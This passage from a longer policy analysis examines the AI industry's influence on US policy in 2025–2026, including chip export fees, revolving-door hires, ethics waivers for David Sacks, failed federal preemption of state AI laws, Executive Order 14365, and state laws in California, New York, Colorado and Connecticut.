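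Companies also announced large investments that Trump could take credit for. The day after the inauguration, Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son joined Trump to present Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. The project has since run into construction delays and funding problems. In August Apple promised to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years. At a White House dinner in September, Trump asked Mark Zuckerberg how much Meta would spend, and Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone then caught him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Such promises require little extra spending from a company that would have built most of the data centers anyway.

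### What the administration gave

On his first day in office, Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, ending developers' duty to report safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed his own AI order. When he asked his new AI adviser, David Sacks, whether it would put America at the forefront, Sacks replied, "Absolutely. We got to win," according to The Information.

The new order called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, counts more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* points out that the plan relies on steps the executive branch can take by itself. The companies therefore did not need Congress,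 where opponents could have blocked the plan, but a later president can cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

Trump signed three orders along with the plan. One required agencies to buy only AI models that are "ideologically neutral", and another promoted exports of American AI. The third sped up permits for large data centers by shortening environmental reviews and opening federal land to builders. Developers badly needed faster permits because labs can't train models without powered buildings to house their chips.

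The companies did not get everything they wanted from the plan. It calls for government evaluations of frontier models, research on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and measures against biological threats, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. It also calls for tighter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to check where a chip is, which Nvidia opposed. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to protect the use of copyrighted material in training, but the plan does not mention copyright.

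### The state's share of Nvidia's China revenue

The chip decisions are the only part of the exchange with a stated price. In July 2025 Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to lift a ban, in force since April, on exports of the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. In August the government agreed to grant export licences to Nvidia and its rival AMD in return for 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

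In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent, a larger share than before. The money was hard to collect legally because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for an export licence application, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

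Officials found a way around both obstacles in January 2026. On January 13 the Commerce Department issued a rule that allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips. The next day Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on importing them. Factories outside the United States make most of Nvidia's chips, but the rule requires a US laboratory to test those bound for China. The chips therefore enter the country, incur the tariff and leave. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, concludes that the two measures together amount to a 25 percent export fee.

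The arrangement may have brought the government less money than the headlines suggested. By July 2026 China had kept its companies from buying the chips, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Customers headquartered in China still accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended that month, Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports. That figure may include chips used outside China, and it does not measure what the government collected.

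The terms of the payment matter more than its size. Export controls exist because some technology is thought too dangerous to sell to a rival, and paying the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous. When a chief executive can negotiate the price of a license with the president, export controls work less like arm's-length regulation and more like a way of making companies depend on the president.

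### Who moved, and where they are now

Three men with backgrounds in technology investing did much to shape Trump's AI policy in 2025. Sacks ran it from the White House, Sriram Krishnan was the senior adviser under him, and Michael Kratsios directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. The table shows how they and six others moved between industry and government.

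| Person | Earlier post | Government post | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder, Craft Ventures | White House AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026 | Co-chair of the president's science and technology council (October 2026) |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House adviser on AI, 2025 to June 2026 | Outside adviser to the White House |
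| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff, Thiel Capital; later managing director, Scale AI | Director, Office of Science and Technology Policy, from 2025 | Same post (July 2026); co-chair of the council with Sacks |
| Emil Michael | Senior executive, Uber | Chief technology officer, Pentagon, from 2025 | A leader of Trump's Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Director, Office of Personnel Management, from 2025 | A leader of the same force (October 2026) |
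| Dean Ball | Think-tank researcher | White House adviser on AI, 2025 | A leader of OpenAI's Strategic Futures unit, from July 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | Investor and former Army officer | Secretary of the Army, 2025 to 2026 | Senior counselor, OpenAI, from November 2026 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Partner, Goldman Sachs | Deputy national security adviser, 2017 to 2018 | President and vice chairman, Meta, from January 2026 |
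| Katrina Mulligan | National security official | Senior Defense Department official under Biden | Head of national security partnerships, OpenAI |

Sacks only partly left the administration in March 2026, moving straight to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Reuters reported. The Daily Signal lists Zuckerberg, Huang and Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, among the council's members. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of its 13 members as executives or investors with large interests in AI. In October the council took on a study of AI's risks on behalf of the Super Intelligence Force, a body of officials Trump had just created, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. The force has no statutory authority, Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

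Krishnan will also keep advising the White House from outside after he leaves, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. Kratsios was still defending the administration's science budget before Congress in July 2026, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

The developers hired more Democrats than the table suggests. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. Two of those at OpenAI came from the office that handed out federal money for chip factories. Those at Anthropic include Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the National Security Council. The group's researchers searched specifically for former Biden officials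 working in AI, as *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) explains, so their list is incomplete and doesn't show how AI compares with other industries. They also acknowledge that the Trump administration pushed some of these people out of government.

### The waivers for David Sacks

A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if it decides that an official's interest is too small to affect the integrity of the work. In March 2025 it gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency, which The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* calls a blanket waiver. A month earlier Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflicts of interest.

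A second memo, in June, covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in the largest AI companies, including xAI and Meta. But he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at a cost to himself, and that the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflict in his firm's holdings.

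Sacks could stay at his firm because he was a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. In a letter published in September (Senator Warren's office, 2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other lawmakers questioned his count of days worked. By then, the administration had been in office for 167 business days. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work, and the lawmakers replied that outsiders could not verify this.

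The waivers show that Sacks could have profited from his own advice, but not that he gave it for that reason. Almost any policy that helps the AI industry would benefit someone with such a wide range of AI investments, so his policies would fit his holdings whether he acted for profit or out of conviction.

### Three ways the revolving door can work

Former officials can sell access to the people they used to work with. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen estimated the value of that access by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year, and stayed down. It had not been falling beforehand. The lobbyists still knew as much about law and procedure, so the sudden drop should reflect the lost connection. The study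 measures what clients will pay for a connection, which may be more than the connection achieves for them.

This finding helps to interpret the hires. Ball and Driscoll could help a company reach officials in an administration that was still in office, while a Biden official hired in 2025 had few contacts left in the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic may have hired former Biden officials for their knowledge or, as the Revolving Door Project sees it, as a bet on the next Democratic president. Both motives are plausible for a company that sells to the Pentagon.

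Officials can also favor a company that may hire them later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found signs of this among patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But officials can also impress an employer by being tough. A 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder.

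OpenAI says Driscoll will advise on how AI can strengthen national security. He joined two months after resigning from the Pentagon, and in Rogelberg's *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026), Gwanhoo Lee of American University asks whether that timing creates a conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that Driscoll favored OpenAI while he ran the Army. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, but they may immediately advise a new employer behind the scenes.

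Cultural capture works through shared assumptions and doesn't require payment. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, argued that these assumptions led financial regulators to adopt the banks' view of the world. Andreessen had a more direct way to spread his views. He said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping to choose staff. An early organization chart of more than two dozen technology figures in the administration included at least four current or former partners of his firm, according to Black's *The Tech People Helping the Trump Administration Shake Up Government*. If an investor helps to pick officials who already agree with him, he has less need to lobby them afterwards.

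### The case for hiring from industry

Most of the people who could ease the government's shortage of AI expertise work or have worked in the industry, but they don't all share its politics. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, led work on AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute under Biden.

Keeping industry people out of government also has drawbacks. Trump made Sean Cairncross, a longtime Republican Party official, his national cyber director although senators had questioned his lack of experience. The White House replaced him in November 2026, and a person familiar with the change told reporters that Trump thought he lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity for large companies, including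 Unilever.

This argument is sound, but it supports recruiting engineers and security specialists better than it supports appointing Sacks, whose main qualification was a career of founding and financing companies. It also doesn't justify letting an adviser keep his investments, because a government can hire an expert and still require him to sell his shares.

### Favors that followed payment and favors with evidence of cause

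Some of the favors that critics link to company gifts came before those gifts, so the gifts cannot have bought them. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order, a year before the inaugural donations. The administration exempted Apple's products from tariffs in April 2025, four months before Apple pledged $600 billion, though Apple had already pledged $500 billion in February.

In other cases, the only evidence connecting a payment to a decision is that the payment came first. The Brockmans gave their $25 million in September 2025, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. But OpenAI had asked for this in March, and Sacks had pushed the idea several times before Trump accepted it. The United Arab Emirates' deal to buy American chips in May 2025 is similar. The Revolving Door Project notes that it came weeks after the man who controls the country's sovereign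 wealth fund had put $2 billion into a crypto company owned by the Trump family. The timing justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show what Trump would have done without the money.

In 2025 Anthropic hired Biden-era Democrats and opposed a ban on state AI rules while other firms courted the president, as Varnham O'Regan described in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Although Anthropic, unlike its rivals, gave no money, it gained as much as they did from the repeal of Biden's AI order and from faster permits. That summer the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Policies that help the whole industry also benefit firms that give nothing, so a company has little reason to pay for them.

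The gifts make more sense as payment for favorable treatment of individual companies, but the evidence that they secured it is mixed. Meta donated to the inauguration and Zuckerberg lobbied Trump to settle the government's antitrust case, yet the trial began in April 2025 as planned. Two weeks after the September dinner, Trump put a $100,000 fee on new visas for the skilled foreign workers whom technology companies hire. The government treated Anthropic much worse in 2026, but that followed a dispute over military uses of its models, so it doesn't show whether a donation would have helped. By then Anthropic was paying Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump.

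There is real evidence that political influence affected two decisions, and in both cases it concerns access to the president more than money. Trump himself described bargaining with Huang over the return of the H20 chip to China. In the spring of 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks persuaded Trump to delay an order on testing new models, and the weaker version Trump signed in June gave the government access up to 30 days before release instead of 90, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Sacks feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

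Influence of this kind depends on particular people staying in their jobs. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that when Sacks and Krishnan stepped back, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took over much of AI policy. Both had made their careers in finance, and Lutnick had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. The change of staff doesn't fully explain the tougher policy, because it coincided with alarm over what new models could do to computer security. Huang, who had won Nvidia the China trade, resigned from the company in November 2026 after reports of two affairs and questions about whether foreign intelligence had targeted him.

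## July 2025 to mid-2026: the attempts to block state AI laws

Trump could speed up permits and reopen chip exports on his own authority, but he could not cancel the state laws that AI companies disliked. For that, the companies needed Congress to pass a preemption law. Their campaign tests the industry's power better than most episodes do because they openly asked for one thing and Congress had to answer.

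*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, so the ban would avoid the 60-vote threshold that stops most legislation. But a reconciliation bill must stick to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on funding, according to Inside Privacy. States would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of new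 federal broadband money, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts at $500 million. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other big technology companies, and Sacks and Kratsios backed it from the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, along with unions, consumer groups and religious organizations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that the moratorium would block at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting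 popular internet grants at risk.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, struck a deal with Cruz for a five-year ban that exempted certain laws, then abandoned the deal. Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it stopped states from passing theirs. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

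The margin was wider than the actual opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it, as MeriTalk reported, and once the deal had collapsed, other supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to remove it.

Even so, the industry lost a vote that needed only a simple majority, although the president's party controlled Congress and his advisers supported the industry's position. Opposition from Republican governors and state lawmakers, not gridlock, explains the loss. They wanted to keep their own power to legislate, and they could reach their senators as easily as Microsoft could.

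### The second attempt, in the defense bill

That autumn the industry's allies turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress passes every year and to which members try to attach provisions that would struggle to pass on their own. In November Trump urged Congress to block state AI laws and suggested using the defense bill. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, his endorsement came shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs an organization financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The visit is evidence of access, but it may not have changed Trump's mind, because Sacks was already pressing for the same policy from inside the administration.

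Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Sacks led the last-minute push to add one to the defense bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). A provision added to a must-pass bill avoids a separate vote, but the members who write the bill have to agree to include it, and members of the armed services committees in both chambers resisted.

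Republicans outside those committees also opposed the provision. Reason (2025) reported that Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy regarded it as federal overreach. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, opposed it too, according to The Washington Stand. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who had supported the idea, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

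Transformer blames the defeats on what the industry's allies asked for. Both proposals would have removed state rules without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. This united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else. The explanation fits Blackburn's stated reason for leaving the deal with Cruz. It also implies that a more modest proposal might have divided the coalition, so the defeats are better evidence of limits on what the companies could demand than of a general lack of influence.

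### The executive order

In November 2025, the White House drafted an executive order against state AI laws but held it back when Republican lawmakers complained that it violated federalism. After the attempt to block those laws through the defense bill failed, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" order, writing that "you can't expect a company to get 50 Approvals," as StateScoop reported. He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025.

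The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program known as BEAD, specifically its "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.
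- Other departments would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI laws.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

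The executive order took effect without needing a vote in Congress. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in Tech Policy Press that the order was "an implicit acknowledgment by the White House" that Congress would not pass a moratorium.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution and federal statutes above state law, but not executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains, and state officials do not work for the president. California's attorney general can therefore keep enforcing a California law after Trump signs an order against it. The order can tell federal lawyers to sue, but the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, notes that it creates no new legal powers and that the government cannot sue a state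 simply for defying it.

Federal lawyers therefore need an argument from the Constitution or a statute. One option is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. But state AI laws generally treat local and out-of-state companies alike. Sehgal (2026) concluded in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, given to Vermont legislators, that the clause probably does not stop states from enforcing state AI laws. Showing that California's law favors local firms would be especially hard, because most of the largest developers are based there.

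A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but Congress has put no agency in charge of AI models. The threat to withhold broadband money has a similar weakness, because Congress decides the terms on which states receive federal funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) cites one expert who thinks the attempt would probably fail if states sued. The order limits the funding ban to what federal law allows.

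The order's threats could influence states even though they were legally weak. Governors might decide that a disputed law was not worth a lawsuit or a delay in federal money, and companies could cite the threats when lobbying for amendments. The order's effect therefore depended on how states reacted, and a state that refused to back down had a good chance of winning in court.

### The March 2026 framework

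On March 20, 2026, Sacks and Kratsios delivered their proposal to Congress, the White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could keep general laws against fraud and child abuse, control over where data centers go, and rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the framework treats as inherently interstate, or punish a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

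Frontier developers would gain the most, because the framework would end state laws on how they build and test their most powerful models and offers little in their place. It does not propose a federal duty to report accidents, for example. It rejects any new federal rulemaking body for AI and leaves oversight to existing regulators and industry-led standards. Under its main provision on frontier models, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the models and plan for their risks, including by consulting the developers.

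The framework has no legal force, and Congress had not enacted it by December 2026. In January, a coalition organized by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity had tried to make preemption easier to accept by asking for it only for a limited period, while Congress wrote lasting rules (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). But Republicans still disagreed about what a national law should contain. Two days before the White House published its framework, Blackburn, the senator who had ended the moratorium, released her own draft of a national law, the Trump America AI Act, which was not the law the companies wanted. According to Alston & Bird, her draft differed from the framework on developers' liability and copyright, and would repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

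### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers. The commission reasons that people expect AI systems to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. It argues that a state law forcing a company to alter its model's answers in this way conflicts with federal law and must give way to the extent of the conflict. The commission gave Colorado's 2024 AI act as its example and voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC 2026).

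The theory works only if obeying a state law deceives someone. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC had not shown how it would, and that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws. The theory is also weakened by the FTC's own wording, which is concerned with undisclosed objectives, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. A company might therefore be able to obey both the state and the FTC by telling users what it had changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its allies objected even to this remedy. They argued in EFF (2026) that a government agency violates the First Amendment by judging which answers are accurate, and that disclaimers would compound the problem.

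The statement has little practical reach. It would be guidance, not a binding rule, and in late November 2026 it was still a proposal. Colorado had already replaced the act that the FTC used as its example. The theory is also of little use against laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, because those laws do not regulate a model's answers.

### What happened in the states

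The industry did better in some states than in Congress. In the table, "passed" means a bill became law in roughly the form the legislature approved, "diluted" means the state weakened it after the legislature approved it, and "blocked" means it never became law.

| Measure | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Passed | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 despite trade groups' requests for a veto |
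| New York RAISE Act | Diluted | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to weaken it |
| Colorado AI act of 2024 | Diluted | The state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Blocked | It collapsed in 2025 after Governor Lamont threatened a veto |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Passed | Governor Lamont signed it in May 2026 despite requests for a veto |

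All four governors are Democrats. In New York and Connecticut the governor did more than the legislature to weaken or stop the rules, and Colorado's governor spent two years asking for a rewrite. One official with a veto is easier to persuade than a majority of lawmakers, and governors are held responsible for their state's economy. At the federal level a veto could not help the companies, because they needed a new law.

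Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also release a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of their risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who disclose dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

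After his veto, Newsom had appointed a group of researchers to advise on AI rules, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, revised SB 53 to match the group's report (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Anthropic endorsed the bill. Meta and OpenAI welcomed the result without openly campaigning for it, while CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members include some of the developers, asked Newsom for a veto. A company can stay on good terms with a governor while its trade association fights a bill, and outsiders cannot easily tell which position the company prefers.

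New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, an assembly member who later ran for Congress. The original version would have barred developers from releasing unsafe models. It would also have applied to companies based on their computing costs, and so covered start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue.

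Governor Kathy Hochul offered instead to sign a text copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After a stalemate, the two sides reached a compromise in which the sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the computing test, but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours and won a new state office to oversee developers. The compromise also lowered the fines, which the legislature had set at $10 million to $30 million and Hochul had first proposed setting at $1 million, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. She signed the bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

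The case for industry influence is stronger here than in Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Industry groups held fundraisers for Hochul and pressed for the changes, eWeek reported, and she proposed a text that much of the industry already found tolerable. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". But Hochul also had a legitimate reason to copy California, since identical rules cost less to follow. Reporting deadlines and fines could have matched California's for that reason alone. No public evidence shows which reason moved her. She signed soon after Trump's order, so the threat to sue did not stop her.

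Colorado's 2024 AI act covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions, and did not single out frontier developers. It required developers and the organizations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results between groups. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking legislators to revise it, and they later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. He also supported the federal moratorium, according to EPIC.

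Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that Colorado's AI act forced developers to build the state's opinions into their products. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reported that the department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law. The executive order supplied no legal argument, so the department relied on the Constitution, alleging that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). On April 27, a judge suspended enforcement with the consent of the state's attorney general, who pointed to the coming rewrite of the law.

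Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the required risk-management programs. Instead, consumers must receive notice when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and an explanation if the decision goes against them. They can also correct their data and ask for a human review. Unlike the old law, the new one does not exempt businesses with fewer than 50 employees.

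A working group appointed by Polis published the draft on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the draft's main features. Trump's order came before the draft, but Polis had asked for changes before the order. In *Colorado's AI Reset*, the lawyers Priebe and Riley (2026) conclude that business pressure and the governor's group did most to change the law's substance, and that the lawsuit and federal hostility sped up the final vote. They also note that the new law omits the provisions the order had criticized most directly.

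Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI law was the industry's biggest success in the states. Whether it counts as capture depends on how well the original law would have worked, which nobody can know because it never took effect. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

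Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont thought the AI bill SB 2 could hamper innovation, and his veto threat ended it in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. In 2026 legislators passed SB 5, which restricts companion chatbots, especially for children, and requires employers to disclose their use of AI in decisions about workers. It also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires the largest developers to set up internal channels for reporting risks. The Senate approved it 32–4 and the House 131–17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*.

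CCIA testified against SB 5 in March. In early May it asked Lamont for a veto, as did NetChoice, another trade group, in its *Veto Request Letter on Connecticut SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Both warned of fragmented state rules. Lamont signed the bill anyway and praised it for balancing child protection, fair treatment of workers and innovation. The industry had made the same argument about fragmentation in 2025, but legislators had since dropped the provisions Lamont disliked most and added protections for children that would have been awkward to veto. Trump's order had also promised to exempt child-safety laws from the proposed preemption.

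### The case for one national rule

Preemption can be defended whatever the industry's motives. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set rules for people who cannot vote there. National security and foreign policy are federal responsibilities, and a model that helps someone build a weapon endangers every state. Conflicting rules are also a heavier burden for a start-up with few lawyers than for Google. These arguments support a national law, and Transformer says that almost everyone prefers federal AI regulation to state regulation.

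Opponents of blocking state laws reply that Congress was not offering a federal replacement. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. It also argues that trillion-dollar companies can absorb the cost of complying, and that China has stayed in the AI race while regulating AI more heavily at the national level than the United States does. States can act while Congress is stuck, and their mistakes are easier to correct, as Colorado's rewrite of its AI law suggests. Opponents have the stronger argument on the 2025 moratorium and the White House framework, because neither would have replaced state duties on frontier developers with binding federal ones.

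CCIA put a price on the patchwork. In November 2025, as Congress debated the defense bill, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate has two parts:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He takes a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3 percent.
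- **Higher tax revenue, $561 billion.** He takes a Penn Wharton projection that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, then counts 17.3 percent of the extra output in each year as federal revenue.

The main error is in the second part, where Wagener credits preemption with the entire effect that Penn Wharton estimated for AI. His calculation therefore assumes that AI would add nothing to economic growth if states kept their laws, although he argues only that adoption would "slow significantly". If uniform rules instead raised the projected gain by 20 percent, his own figure for contracts, the effect would be much smaller: about $112 billion in extra tax revenue, for a total of about $151 billion. He gives no evidence for the 20 percent.

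Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the savings at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because Wagener chose a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. Both versions leave out any benefit from the laws that preemption would remove, such as preventing fraud or discrimination.

The US Chamber of Commerce also reports large costs. Crenshaw writes for the Chamber that if every state adopted rules like Colorado's 2024 act, the country could lose 92,000 jobs by one model and up to 713,000 by another. These estimates are for similar policies but differ nearly eightfold, so they give legislators little to rely on. Such figures may still have helped lobbyists, but they did not win the votes in Congress.

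Frontier developers also face a much smaller patchwork than the count of 131 new laws suggests. California, New York and Connecticut regulate them directly, and Connecticut uses the same thresholds as the other two states (Morrison Foerster 2026). Hochul's rewrite also brought New York's duties close to California's. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day one. The states had begun to produce something like a common standard. In July 2026, two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace parts of that standard with federal duties.

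## August 2025 to June 2026: the super PACs and the New York primary

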